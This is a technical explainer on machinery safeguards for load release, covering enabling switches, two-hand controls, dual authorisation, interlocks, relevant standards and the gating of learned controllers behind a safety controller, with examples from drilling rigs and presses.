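# Enabling switches and dual authorisation for releasing loads under automated control

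## Holding and releasing a load: the basic terms

On a drilling rig, a hoisted clamp called an elevator grips a length of steel pipe, lifts it upright and carries it above a floor where people work. The crew lowers the pipe into a second device at the rig floor, the spider, which grips it with wedges called slips. The elevator then opens to fetch the next length. Before the elevator opens, the spider has to be bearing the weight of that particular pipe, and nobody should be standing where the pipe could fall. Someone with the authority to release the pipe has to want it released at that step of the job. The sensors and valves also have to be working, since a broken sensor can indicate that the pipe is gripped when it isn't.

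Cranes, helicopters, lifeboats and factory robots pose similar problems in controlling the release of a load. Engineers address these with switches that a person must hold, controls that need two hands or two movements, devices that check the state of the load, and procedures that need two people. The general standards describe most of these measures in terms of starting and stopping a movement, which is a poor description of releasing a load.

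### Stopping and letting go

For most machines, the safe response to trouble is to stop. *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition of the general design standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the principle that a machine should start when its controls apply voltage or fluid pressure and stop when they remove it. A cut cable then stops the machine automatically. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the law on machinery sold in the Union, also requires that a machine's drives must lose their energy supply once the machine has stopped. If a saw stops unnecessarily, the operator loses a few minutes and restarts it.

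Opening a clamp cannot be undone, because closing the jaws will not catch a pipe that is already falling. Removing energy can also be dangerous. If hydraulic pressure holds the jaws shut, a burst hose opens them. The clamp must therefore keep its grip on the pipe when power or signal is lost. ISO's draft requires that, when the power fails, machinery either restrain loads that could move under their own weight or let people lower them safely. Under the European Union's Regulation, a machine must not drop a piece it is holding when power or communications fail, and lifting machinery must keep its load from falling unexpectedly when the operator stops operating it. The Regulation does not cover ships or mobile offshore units, so it can apply to a clamp on a land rig but not to the same clamp on a drillship. Lifting magnets and vacuum pads may not fully meet the rule against inadvertent dropping,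 and their makers must state the limits of use in the instructions.

A fail-safe state is the harmless condition that a machine goes into when something breaks. For a saw this means having no power, and for a pipe elevator it means staying closed. The designer can keep the elevator closed mechanically, either with a spring that closes the jaws, so that power is used only to open them, or with a wedge that lets the pipe's weight tighten the grip. One fault may then need two different responses. If the radio link to the rig floor drops out, the hoist should stop and the elevator should stay closed. An emergency stop that cut power to both would be safe only if the elevator needed no power to hold the pipe.

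ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the published edition of the same standard, calls the opposite case a failure to danger, meaning any malfunction in the machinery or its power supply that increases the risk. Over a rig floor, an elevator that sticks shut delays the job, while one that opens by itself may kill someone, so holding on is the right default. For a helicopter's hook, failing to open can be the worse fault, because the crew may have to drop a snagged load to save the aircraft.

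### What a person has to do

An enabling switch is one that a person must hold in its working position for a machine to move. Holding it permits motion but does not start it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020) covers a common type. While the person holds the switch, a separate start control can begin the operation, and letting go both stops the machine and blocks a new start. Suppose the elevator's operator has such a switch in one hand and an "open" button under the other. The jaws open only if the operator presses the button while squeezing the switch, so accidentally bumping the button alone does not release the pipe.

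A hold-to-run control, which older texts call a dead-man control, combines the permission and the command by running the machine only while a person holds it. The European Union requires such controls for the movements of powered lifting machinery, except movements that carry no risk of collision. They work very well on the hoist, where the pipe stops in mid-air when the operator lets go. They are much less effective on the jaws, because an operator who starts to open the clamp and then sees a mistake has only a fraction of a second to let go before the pipe slips, and letting go after that does not help. The stopping function of an enabling switch has the same weakness, so when releasing a load, both controls are useful almost only before the jaws open.

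A two-hand control is a hold-to-run control that one person must hold with both hands at the same time, which keeps those hands out of the machinery. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the standard for these devices, it protects only the person using it. For example, an operator with a hand on each button cannot get a finger caught in the elevator's jaws, but can still drop the pipe on a colleague.

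A two-action control requires one person to make two distinct movements, such as lifting a cover and then pulling a lever. Aviation rules call it a dual actuation device. It guards against accidental operation, such as a sleeve catching on the lever, and so helps to meet the general European requirement that a hazardous control respond only to deliberate action. It does not guard against a deliberate action based on a mistaken belief, because the operator will make both movements. *Tubular stand building control systems and methods* (Neuville, Begnaud and Cole, 2021), a patent for a rig control system, describes how such a mistake can happen. The crew is joining several lengths of pipe into a longer section, the steps look alike, and the operator loses track. Believing that a new section is about to begin, the operator opens the spider while it is holding a half-built one.

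Dual authorisation requires two different people to each consent before an action can happen, whereas a two-action control needs only one person. Two buttons at opposite ends of the floor are not dual authorisation if one person can walk across and press both. *Dual authorization*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires at least two authorised people, each capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. That capability matters because a second person who cannot see the pipe and presses whenever the first one asks adds little. On the rig, the second person might stand where they can see whether the slips have gripped.

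NIST writes for security, where the main worry is a disloyal insider, while over a rig floor it is more likely to be an honest mistake. In both settings, a second consent takes time. G5 Cyber Security's copy of the agency's fuller guidance, *NIST SP 800-53*, therefore includes a caution about situations that need an immediate response.

### What the machine checks

An interlock is a device or program that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. On the rig, it can keep the elevator from opening until the spider has closed, whatever the operator believes about the job. However, an interlock checks only the stated conditions, which may not be enough to make the action safe. The crew needs the spider to be gripping the pipe, but the sensor may detect only that the spider is closed. A closed spider is usually gripping the pipe, but when it isn't, the interlock will still allow the elevator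 to open and drop the pipe.

An override, also called a bypass, is an authorised, temporary suspension of an interlock. One may be needed at the start of a run because, as Neuville and colleagues point out, neither device is gripping anything yet, so an interlock that waits for a grip signal would block the first step. A defeat is an unauthorised act that makes a safeguard ineffective, such as taping down an enabling switch or wiring a sensor so that it always reports "closed". An override and a defeat can leave the clamp in the same physical condition, but with an override, someone responsible has agreed to the suspension and it has an end.

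A command that passes a check when given can also be unsafe by the time it takes effect. A stored open command is one given while the load's weight holds the grip shut, and it takes effect when the weight comes off. For example, an operator presses "open" while a pipe's weight keeps the jaws wedged, then turns to something else. When the pipe later touches down for a moment, the jaws open, even though nobody chose to release the pipe then. Every control described so far checks whether a command is proper when a person gives it. These controls don't prevent a delayed release unless the system also cancels the command when the clamp fails to open, or checks the conditions again at the instant of release.

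### How reliable the safeguard has to be

A safety function is something a machine does to reduce a risk, and whose failure can immediately increase that risk. An example is keeping the elevator shut unless the spider holds the pipe. A chain of parts usually performs the function. In this example, a sensor detects the state of the spider, logic processes the signal, and a valve locks or unlocks the elevator. A dangerous failure anywhere in the chain may be enough to lose the function.

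One remedy is redundancy, which means fitting a second part that can do the job if the first one fails. The main threat to it is common-cause failure, where one event or error makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. IFA (2017), the German Social Accident Insurance's institute for occupational safety, gives contamination, overheating and short circuits as typical causes that can disable both channels of a control system. As an illustration, suppose each of two spider sensors gives a false "closed" once in 1,000 checks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together once in a million checks. If one false reading in twenty comes from something that affects both, such as drilling mud packed around the pair, both would be wrong about once in 20,000 checks. A third identical sensor in the same mud would barely help, though one that works on a different principle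 might. Dual authorisation has the same weakness, because two people who rely on one faulty display will make the same mistake.

ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems, is one of two standards that supply the usual grades of reliability. It has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. *Performance Level (PL)*, a summary by the manufacturer Schneider Electric, defines level d as an average probability of dangerous failure of between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper end of that range, a clamp running continuously would fail dangerously about once every 114 years on average, and a group of 1,000 would have a dangerous failure about every six weeks. Such a failure drops a load only if someone also attempts a wrong release while the safeguard is out of action.

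IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It measures reliability in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. For functions needed no more than once a year, it uses the chance of failure on each demand. For these functions, SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure per 1,000 demands, according to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. For functions needed more often, it uses dangerous failures per hour, as performance levels do. The hourly measure suits the elevator because it has to stay shut during every lift, many times a day.

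The grades cover how well a safeguard performs its function, not whether that function is the right one. Lundteigen (2026), in the university text *Functional Safety*, explains that a SIL also brings requirements for fault tolerance and for avoiding systematic faults, which are errors built in through specification, design or software. Reliability calculations cannot always include these faults. IFA adds that the safety-related parts of a control system reduce risk only if their function was correctly defined from the start. For example, an interlock that checks only that the spider is closed could have components that meet level e and still let the pipe fall whenever the spider is closed but not gripping it.

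### Programmed sequences and learned controllers

Much automation of this kind follows a fixed sequence. In one version of the control system that Neuville and colleagues patented, a drum with raised cams sets the sequence. The cams press on valves that lock or unlock the controls of the elevator and the spider. At every step of assembling a section, at least one of the two controls is locked. When the operator commands the next step, an actuator turns the drum by one notch. The actuator cannot turn the drum again until it is reset by a signal that the elevator or spider has closed and gripped. An engineer can check the design for mistakes by putting the drum on a bench, turning it through every position and writing down which clamp could open at each one.

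A learned controller is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or trial and error, not from rules written by an engineer. It might use camera images and the weight on the hoist to decide when to open the elevator. After training, it may open the elevator at the right moment in thousands of practice runs, including runs with awkward lighting or bent pipe that would cause errors in a fixed program. Yet it need not contain a rule that says "only if the spider is gripping". It may instead respond to a cue that coincided with a good grip during training, such as the position of a crew member who always stepped back at that point. Testing can show how the controller behaves in the cases tried, but it cannot list every case in which the elevator would open, as turning the drum can.

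Safety engineers have had a milder form of this argument before. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many doubted that software should take over safety tasks from hard-wired relays, because it was harder to understand, easier to change, and could hide faults until an unusual condition triggered them. Industry came to accept software for those tasks under standards such as IEC 61508, first published in 1998, which govern how engineers specify, write and test it. Those methods depend heavily on having a specification to check the program against, which a learned controller may lack.

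A safety controller is a separate system, conventionally programmed or hard-wired, that alone can permit a dangerous action. A rig can add one to use a learned controller without trusting it to release the load. The learned controller guides the pipe, but its "open" output is only a request to the safety controller. The elevator's valve stays locked until the safety controller has the spider's grip signal and whatever human consent the rig requires.

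## Enabling switches and hold-to-run controls

People often have to work beside a machine that is still running. A programmer stands next to a robot arm to lead it through a new task, or a mechanic watches a moving conveyor to find out why it jams. A fence cannot protect someone who has to work inside it. A Japanese study of networked safety systems in factories (Umezaki, Shimizu and colleagues, 2020, *製造現場におけるIoTを活用した安全管理システムに関する研究*) looked at 109 deaths between 2014 and 2018 in which a machine trapped or struck a worker. In 85 of them, the worker was close to a dangerous part that nobody had stopped.

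A person can carry a hold-to-run button as a safeguard, and it stops the machine when they let go. Some people squeeze harder when frightened, so an enabling switch has a third position that stops the machine if they do.

### The three positions

IEC 60947-5-8, the IEC's standard for three-position switches, defines position 1 as the state in which nobody is pressing the switch, its contacts are open and the machine cannot run. A light squeeze moves the switch to position 2, which closes the contacts and permits the machine to run. The contacts open again if the operator lets go, which returns the switch to position 1, or squeezes harder, which pushes it into position 3.

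When the operator relaxes from position 3, the switch passes back through the middle position. The contacts must stay open throughout, so the operator can get permission back only by letting go completely and squeezing again. Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues explain why in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*. Someone who has clenched a switch in fright and stopped a robot will soon loosen their grip. If the contacts closed on the way back, the robot could start moving again before anyone had checked that it was safe.

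The standard also limits the force needed to hold the switch in the middle position to 10 newtons for a finger, 20 for a hand and 25 for a foot (10 newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram). Pushing further into position 3 must take at least twice the force needed to reach or hold the middle. For example, if a hand switch takes 15 newtons to close and hold, pushing it into position 3 must take at least 30. The first edition, from 2006, capped the holding force at 10 newtons for every switch.

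An enabling switch must not be red, because people might confuse it with an emergency stop. Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues write in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety* that an emergency stop depends on a person recognising the danger and deciding to act, while an enabling switch uses whatever the hand does without thinking.

### What startled people do with their hands

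Manufacturers routinely state that a startled person will either let go or clench. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* and B-COMMAND's *Accept Enabling Switches* both say this without giving data. A note to the same effect in the 1999 American robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, refers to tests without identifying them. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues cite that note in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, and also point to work at the Japanese labour ministry's Research Institute of Industrial Safety.

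Several years earlier, Fukaya, Ikeda and colleagues at that institute had published *Improvement of Operation Devices Suitable for Aged Workers* (1993), which describes an experiment with 25 people, 16 of them aged 60 or over. Each person stood in front of an industrial robot, holding a control box in both hands. The box had two green buttons, which sent the arm to the left or right and kept it working there while held down, and a red emergency stop between them. After some practice runs with the robot behaving normally, the experimenters asked the participants to continue the same task and to press the red button in the unlikely event that the robot ran away. A few seconds later, the experimenters made the robot run away.

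They exposed each participant to one of three levels of danger. At the lowest level, the arm swept past half a metre in front of the person. At the middle level, it rushed to within about 20 centimetres of the person's body. At the highest level, it also hit a piece of polystyrene on the table, which flew towards the person.

People who felt little danger kept pressing the green button. As their sense of danger grew, they let go, then went for the emergency stop, and at the extreme pressed the green button harder, which on that control box drove the robot. The researchers had not expected this last reaction and put it down to an inborn reflex that bends the thumb.

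The paper does not report how many people reacted in each way, and with 25 people spread over three levels, the numbers must have been small. It is good evidence that clenching happens, but not of how often. The participants also pressed buttons on a box, whereas many enabling switches fill the whole hand. Even so, clenching appeared where the danger felt greatest, which is a strong argument against two-position controls. Adding a third position is an inexpensive remedy, and it is justified even without an exact rate of clenching.

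Umezaki and Shimizu, who had both worked on the 1993 study, reported a small trial of three-position switches in 2020. It suggested that people respond quickly if they know when the danger will come, and perhaps also if they know only what form it will take, but it had too few participants to be sure. If the pattern holds, reaction times from volunteers who expect a surprise will make the switch look better than it is, and the deception in the earlier experiment was worth the trouble.

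Other experiments dealt with a separate stop button. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, studied how the button's size and position affect the time people take to stop a robot. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* measured how far a robot arm overran before someone pressed the button, and how often people failed to respond. An enabling switch's third position does not help people who fail to respond, because they will leave the switch in the middle position, as would the Japanese participants who did not feel threatened and kept pressing.

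### From the contacts to the stop

Electrical contacts can weld shut. If a switch had only one contact and it welded, the machine would stay enabled after the operator let go.

One defence against welded contacts is positive opening, also called direct opening, in which the operator's push forces the contacts apart through rigid parts rather than a spring. Because the "on" position is in the middle, a hard squeeze can break a weld, as Fukaya and colleagues pointed out. On B-COMMAND's small single-contact model, this takes a push of at least 30 newtons. But positive opening works only from position 2 to position 3, when the operator clenches. If the operator lets go instead, a spring has to separate the contacts, and it may not be strong enough to break a weld.

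Designers usually guard against a welded contact by fitting two contacts and letting the machine run only while both are closed. If one welds, the other still opens when the operator lets go, and the machine stops. A monitoring circuit registers a fault when one contact opens and the other stays closed, and it can keep the machine out of use until someone replaces the switch. Without this monitoring, the first weld would go unnoticed, and if the second contact later welded too, letting go of the switch would no longer stop the machine.

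IDEC states that an enabling system on an industrial robot normally has to reach performance level d with a Category 3 design, in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. Two contacts and a safety controller can achieve this, but the contacts share one housing and one button, so salt water that gets inside could short both at once. IEC 60947-5-8 warns that moisture or a corrosive atmosphere may call for additional requirements, and both are common on a rig floor.

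The machine then combines the signal from the contacts with the separate start command. Umezaki and colleagues write the general logic of such a safeguard as

W = I · S

where I is the command to run, S is the safety signal and W is the output that lets the machine run. Each is either 0 or 1, so W is 1 only when both I and S are 1. Squeezing the switch into its middle position sets S to 1, and letting go or clenching sets it to 0.

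This arrangement fails if the controller accepts a start button that is already pressed, because squeezing the enabling switch then starts the machine. The controller should therefore respond only to a start command that begins after the switch has closed. Omron, another manufacturer, similarly notes that the operator has to reset the cycle after the switch has stopped it.

IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls for the same off-on-off pattern in three-position devices. It also requires designers to choose and place the device so that people cannot easily defeat it, for instance with tape.

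### Robot pendants, hoists and joysticks

A teaching pendant is the hand-held control a programmer uses to move a robot step by step and record its positions. The American standard made three-position switches compulsory on pendants from June 2001, and ISO adopted the requirement in its own robot standard, ISO 10218-1, in 2006. ISO has since revised that standard, most recently in 2025, so a designer today needs the newer text. The 2006 version, as Fukui and colleagues quote it, is still a useful list of what can go wrong with a hand-held switch.

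The enabling switch had to work independently of the other motion controls. Dropping it was not allowed to cause a fault that let the robot move, and if the safety system lost power, the switch's output had to signal a stop. Some pendants have two switches so that a tired programmer can change hands without interrupting the work. On those, fully squeezing either switch had to stop the robot, regardless of the other switch's position. When two people were inside the fence, each with their own enabling device, the robot could move only while both held their devices in the middle position.

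The rule for two people is meant to protect each of them, so it differs from dual authorisation despite the resemblance. Each device protects only the person who holds it, which Omron lists as a disadvantage. A helper holding a grip switch can stop the robot if it comes too close, but has not agreed to the programmer's next move and may not know what it is. Under the American standard, the programmer alone controls where the robot goes.

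Lifting equipment can also use an enabling switch. IEC 60947-5-8 includes a hoist controller and a joystick among its examples of devices with one built in. On a driller's joystick, the switch could be a trigger that the driller squeezes while moving the lever. The lever then acts as the start control, and if a sleeve catches on it while the trigger is released, the equipment does not move.

These examples are illustrative and do not oblige anyone to fit an enabling switch to a crane or a drilling console. European rules require hold-to-run control on lifting machinery, which a lever that springs back to neutral can provide. Offshore rigs also come under other rules, including those of the classification society DNV and Norway's NORSOK standards, and the IEC examples do not determine what those rules require. IEC 60947-5-8 covers only electrical switches, so it excludes hydraulic and pneumatic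 controls such as the cam-operated valves in the rig system that Neuville and colleagues patented.

### What a held switch cannot tell

A closed enabling switch shows that something is pressing it with the right force. This is normally the operator's hand, but the operator may be looking elsewhere.

Fukaya and colleagues sorted operators' mistakes into errors of judgement, errors of perception and slips. An operator makes an error of judgement by misjudging which way a complicated part will move next, and an error of perception by starting a machine without seeing a colleague hidden behind it. A slip might be a hand sliding onto the start button. An enabling switch is good at catching slips, because a stray hand is unlikely to squeeze one control and press another. It is less useful against the other two kinds of error, because the operator intends the action and will be holding the switch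 correctly. Sugimoto and Ikeda (1988), in *The Construction of Man-Machine Interface for Remote Control Robot*, assumed that operators would inevitably give wrong commands, so they placed the main interlock on the robot's side.

Umezaki and colleagues write the requirement for a safety signal as the inequality S ≥ S′, where S is the true state (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) and S′ is the signal the device sends. The signal may wrongly indicate "unsafe", which causes some delay, but must never wrongly indicate "safe". Good circuit design can come close to meeting this requirement when components fail. However, an enabling switch that works perfectly can still violate it, because the switch sends a 1 whenever it is in the middle position, whether or not the machine's next action is safe.

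Holding the switch is also tiring. Miyauchi and colleagues note that teaching a robot can take a whole day. As programmers concentrate on the task, their grip slackens or tightens without their noticing, and either change stops the robot unnecessarily. The engineers' remedy is a middle position that takes little force to hold and a position 3 that takes clearly more force to reach.

The best size for that step depends on the user's hand. Kamatani and colleagues at IDEC compared three of the company's grip switches. The stiffest took about 12 newtons to hold and 46 to push into position 3, while the two lighter ones took 3 or 4 to hold and about 27 to 30 to push through. When 42 people ranked the switches, those with longer hands were more likely to prefer the stiffest for the step into position 3, and those with shorter hands tended to choose the lightest and slimmest. The company's engineers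 suspected that people with long hands, who tend to have a stronger grip, would push through a light switch by accident. The survey recorded preferences and did not test anyone while frightened, so it cannot show which switch would work best in an emergency. Thick gloves would change the feel of all three, and a rig would need its own trials.

On a cabled pendant, opening the switch contacts breaks a circuit directly. A radio pendant has to send repeated messages that the operator is still holding the switch, and the machine must treat a loss of messages as the switch being released. The designer has to decide how long after the last message the machine may still treat the switch as held. IEC (2016) covers cableless control separately within IEC 60204-1 and refers designers to another standard, IEC 62745.

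Umezaki and colleagues give a formula for the useful life of any safety signal:

L ≤ t − τ − (C + B)

Here τ is when the system begins to check for danger, t is a moment just before harm could occur, C is the time the check takes and B is the time needed to avoid the harm. Suppose a robot could hit someone one second after a check begins, the check takes 0.1 seconds and the arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop. The permission can then last no more than 0.3 seconds without renewal. A radio system that waited half a second before treating a lost signal as the operator letting go of the switch would be too slow, even if every part worked as designed.

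A radio pendant also has no cable to limit where the operator can stand, so someone can hold its switch correctly from behind a wall, where they cannot see the load.

### Permission to move and permission to let go

The formula depends on B, the time needed to avoid the harm. For a robot arm, that is its stopping time, but a dropped load has no equivalent. In the 0.3 seconds a quick operator takes to react, a pipe in free fall drops about 44 centimetres. There may also be nothing to startle the operator before the jaws open, because a clamp about to release the wrong pipe can look just like one about to release the right one.

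On many machines, letting go of the enabling switch cuts power to the drives. As with an emergency stop, this is safe only if the gripper needs no power to stay shut. The switch should act only on the power that opens the jaws, so that letting go of the switch or clenching it leaves the load where it is.

That is the right result for a hanging pipe, but it is wrong for a gripper that has closed on somebody's fingers, because the jaws then need to open. A switch with only one kind of "off" cannot provide both responses. If the operator panics halfway through a release, stopping might leave the jaws half open with the pipe hanging on one edge, so the designer has to decide whether the jaws should stay there, close again or finish opening.

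The most serious problem is that the operator may already be squeezing the switch when the command to open arrives. A driller with an enabling trigger holds it in the middle position the whole time they are lifting a pipe and swinging it across the floor, so S has been 1 for perhaps a minute by the time the pipe is over the spider. An accidental bump on the "open" button can then open the jaws, because the driller is already squeezing the trigger that was supposed to guard against it.

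The same thing happens if a learned controller moves the pipe while the driller holds the enabling switch. With a single shared switch, the squeeze that lets the controller move the pipe also lets it drop the pipe. The jaws need their own enabling switch, which the driller squeezes only after a request to release that particular pipe. The safety controller should reject any squeeze that began before the request and cancel the permission as soon as the jaws have opened or the attempt has failed.

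## Two-hand controls

A two-hand control occupies both of the worker's hands, whereas an enabling switch leaves one free to reach into the machine. Two-hand controls are most common on presses. A worker lays a piece of metal on the lower half of a tool, and the upper half comes down with enough force to cut or bend the metal or crush a hand.

After placing the metal, the operator moves to two buttons. The press starts to close only when both are down, and the operator has to keep holding them until the danger has passed. Holding them also keeps the operator in one place, away from the tool, although people tend to think of the buttons only as a way to start the machine, according to *New Standards Defining the Basics of Manual Workstations*, a white paper from Axelent, which makes machine guards. Letting go of either button ends the control's output, and the press then has to stop before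 a hand could reach the tool. In most designs, the operator must release both buttons before starting another stroke.

Many presses reopen automatically after closing, when the operator may already have released the controls. *Two-hand controls* (2020), a safety flyer from the International Social Security Association (ISSA), therefore calls for another safeguard on these presses, such as a light curtain, unless their design removes the hazard.

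### The types in ISO 13851

ISO 13851, the 2019 standard on two-hand controls, divides them into types I, II and III, and splits type III into A, B and C. All of them require both hands, end the output when the operator releases either button, and must be hard to operate by accident or to defeat.

| Type | Must the operator release both buttons before the next start? | Must the operator press both buttons within 0.5 seconds? | Minimum reliability |
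|---|---|---|---|
| I | No | No | Performance level c |
| II | Yes | No | Performance level d, category 3 |
| IIIA | Yes | Yes | Performance level c |
| IIIB | Yes | Yes | Performance level d, category 3 |
| IIIC | Yes | Yes | Performance level e, category 4 |

Suppose a worker tapes down one button of a press's two-hand control. With a type I control, the worker can then run the press repeatedly with one hand. A type II control allows one stroke but blocks the next, because the taped button is never released. With type III, even the first stroke fails unless the worker presses the other button within half a second of taping. After a failed attempt, the worker has to release both buttons and start again. Type I has neither of these safeguards, so ISO tells designers to assess the risk carefully before choosing it.

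Types IIIA, IIIB and IIIC respond to the operator's hands in the same way and differ only in how reliably they do it. Category 4 covers faults that build up unnoticed, as well as the single faults that category 3 covers. The standard leaves the choice of type for a particular machine to the risk assessment, or to a separate standard for that kind of machine if one exists.

### How far away the buttons must be

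A press takes a moment to stop, and a hand can travel some way in that moment. The buttons must be far enough from the tool that an operator who lets go and reaches in arrives after the press has stopped. ISSA gives the formula

S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance between the buttons and the danger area, K is the assumed speed of the hand, T is the response time of the whole system and C is an additional distance. K is 1,600 millimetres per second. C is 250 millimetres for uncovered buttons and can be zero for buttons with covers. The extra distance is needed because fingers can stretch towards the tool while the palm still holds the button down.

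For a press with a response time of 0.30 seconds and uncovered buttons,

S = 1,600 × 0.30 + 250 = 730 mm

If the controls have covers that allow C to be set to zero, the minimum distance is 480 millimetres. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds 160 millimetres.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, calculates the overall response time by adding the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. The 0.30 seconds might consist of 0.05 for the controls, 0.22 for the press and 0.03 for tolerance. An engineer who measures the total instead of calculating it uses the longest of ten measurements.

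The formula comes from earlier practice, and the current edition of the standard on positioning safeguards, ISO 13855:2024, changes it. ISO now calls S the separation distance and T the overall system response time. Pilz gives the new formula as

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub>, which replaces C, is the distance part of the body can reach past the safeguard before the safeguard responds. Z is a further allowance for factors such as measurement error and brake wear.

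The change matters most for uncovered buttons. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, an article by a machinery safety firm working from the draft text, reports that the additional distance for these buttons has risen from 250 to 550 millimetres. The same press would then need 1,600 × 0.30 + 550 = 1,030 millimetres, even with Z set to zero, so a designer using the older formula would put the buttons 300 millimetres too close. Pilz lists a speed of 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms, but allows 1,600 where the higher speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, as it does here.

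The American rule produces a much shorter distance. eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, the workplace safety rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations, multiplies the stopping time by 63 inches (about 1,600 millimetres) per second and adds no further distance. The press in the example would need slightly more than 18.9 inches, or 480 millimetres. The rule requires each button to be protected against unintended operation, but a raised ring could provide that protection and still let the operator's fingers stretch forward. For uncovered buttons, the ISO distances are more cautious.

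The American rule requires both hands to press concurrently but sets no half-second limit. If someone interrupts a stroke, all operators must release their buttons before the press can continue, except on some controls from before September 1971. Where workers feed the press by hand, a monitor must also check the brake on every stroke. As the brake wears, a button distance that was safe at installation can become too short, and the monitor then blocks the next stroke.

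Some mechanical presses cannot stop partway. Once the clutch engages, the crank completes its turn whatever the operator does. These presses use a two-hand trip, which needs both hands to start the stroke but cannot stop it. The operator's only protection is being too far away to reach the tool before it closes, so the American formula uses the closing time in place of the stopping time:

T<sub>m</sub> = (1/2 + 1/N) × time for one turn of the crank

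N is the number of points in each turn of the crank at which the clutch can engage. With one such point and a crank that turns once a second, T<sub>m</sub> is 1.5 seconds and the buttons must be more than 94.5 inches (about 2.4 metres) away. With four points, the distance halves. Releasing a pipe is more like this kind of press, because the operator cannot undo the release.

### Keeping one hand from doing the work of two

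An operator paid by the piece has a reason to look for a way to press both buttons and keep a hand free. ISO's standard for two-hand controls deals separately with several methods: one hand, a hand and the elbow of the same arm, the forearms or elbows, a hand and another part of the body, or an object that blocks a button.

The position of the buttons can make it harder to operate a two-hand control without using both hands. If the buttons are at least 260 millimetres apart, the thumb and little finger of one hand cannot reach both. At 550 millimetres, neither can the hand and elbow of one arm. Mounting the buttons at least 1,100 millimetres above the floor makes it hard to use a knee or hip. Where there is no room for such spacing, a designer can put a barrier between the buttons or cover them so that a hand has to enter from a particular direction. Schmersal, which makes two-hand control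 panels, fits covers over the buttons to keep people from using an elbow, stomach, hip or knee.

Covers are less effective against an object wedged into a button, but the half-second limit and the need to release both buttons stop most such attempts. The control needs both a good layout and the right logic, because tape can easily defeat a type I control even if its buttons are well spaced, and an operator can easily work a type III control with one hand if its buttons are side by side.

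An operator can also defeat the safeguard by moving the whole control closer to the danger area. The American rule requires controls to be fixed so that only a supervisor or safety engineer can relocate them. For portable controls, ISSA recommends a heavy stand or lockable castors, and a spacer such as a ring to maintain the distance from the danger area. ISO 13855:2024 does not apply to a hand-held two-hand control that someone can carry closer than the separation distance. A remote control box hanging from a driller's neck would have this problem because, although it keeps both hands busy, the driller can walk under the pipe with it.

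### Other people at the machine

A two-hand control does not protect a colleague who reaches into the press from the other side. European rules once allowed it as the only safeguard on a hydraulic press, and Britain objected that this left other workers at risk, particularly at presses loaded and unloaded by hand. *Two-Hand Control at Hydraulic Presses* (2012), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the restriction that followed in November 2011.

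For presses supplied from then on, a two-hand control could be the only safeguard for its users if it was of type IIIC, the most reliable type, and the opening to the tool was no more than 650 millimetres wide. The press also needed as many two-hand controls as operators. Guards, fixed workstations or light curtains had to protect everyone else, including anyone who could reach in through an opening on the far side. Axelent adds that the operator must be able to see the whole accessible danger zone from the buttons, to avoid starting the press while someone is inside the zone.

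When several people operate an American mechanical press, each has a pair of buttons. Everyone must hold down both buttons at the same time, and the press stops if anyone lifts a hand. ISO's half-second limit applies only to the two buttons in each pair, so the operators do not have to start pressing at the same moment. Like the enabling devices held by two people inside a robot's fence, these controls protect each operator and are not dual authorisation.

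### Enable buttons on blowout preventer panels

Two-hand operation can also prevent accidental commands, even when the operator is far from the machinery. A blowout preventer, for example, is a stack of large valves that can seal an oil well, if necessary by cutting through the drill pipe. On a floating rig it often sits on the seabed, out of the operator's reach, so the danger is that someone at the control panel will lean on the wrong button.

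One button disconnects the upper part of the stack so that the rig can move away. Pressing it by accident could disconnect the rig while the well still depends on the weight of drilling fluid in the riser, the large pipe between the seabed and the rig, to help hold back its pressure.

eCFR's *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?*, the section of the American offshore rules that covers these preventers, requires barriers on the panels to prevent accidental disconnection. Panels must have "enable buttons, or a similar feature" to ensure that every critical function takes two hands. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) already required enable buttons for the same purpose, but did not mention a similar feature. The newer wording leaves room for other designs, such as a touchscreen equivalent.

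On a push-and-hold panel, the operator holds down the enable button with one hand and presses the button for the chosen function with the other, so a sleeve that catches only the function button has no effect. The enable button has to spring back when the operator lets go. If it stayed down, or kept the panel armed for several seconds, one hand could press both buttons in turn, or an accidental knock could then trigger the function. Some release controls on aircraft and lifeboats use two movements in sequence, which needs other precautions.

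The enable button works like the enabling switches on robots. ISO excludes enabling devices from its two-hand standard, although it acknowledges that some of them, and some crane controls, may fit the standard's definition of a two-hand control. The American rule requires two-handed operation but sets no spacing between the buttons and no half-second limit. A designer could take both requirements from the ISO standard. Spacing would also help prevent a heavy object that fell across the panel from pressing both buttons at once.

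Besides the buttons, the offshore rule requires companies to have written procedures that include techniques for preventing accidental disconnection. The people who operate the equipment must also be trained in well control and know the hardware.

### Two hands and one mistaken belief

A rig could use the same pair of buttons for the elevator's "open" command, with a half-second limit between the two presses. If something bumped the "open" button after the driller had been squeezing an enabling trigger for a minute, the bump would come too late to open the elevator. The driller would have to release both controls and press them again.

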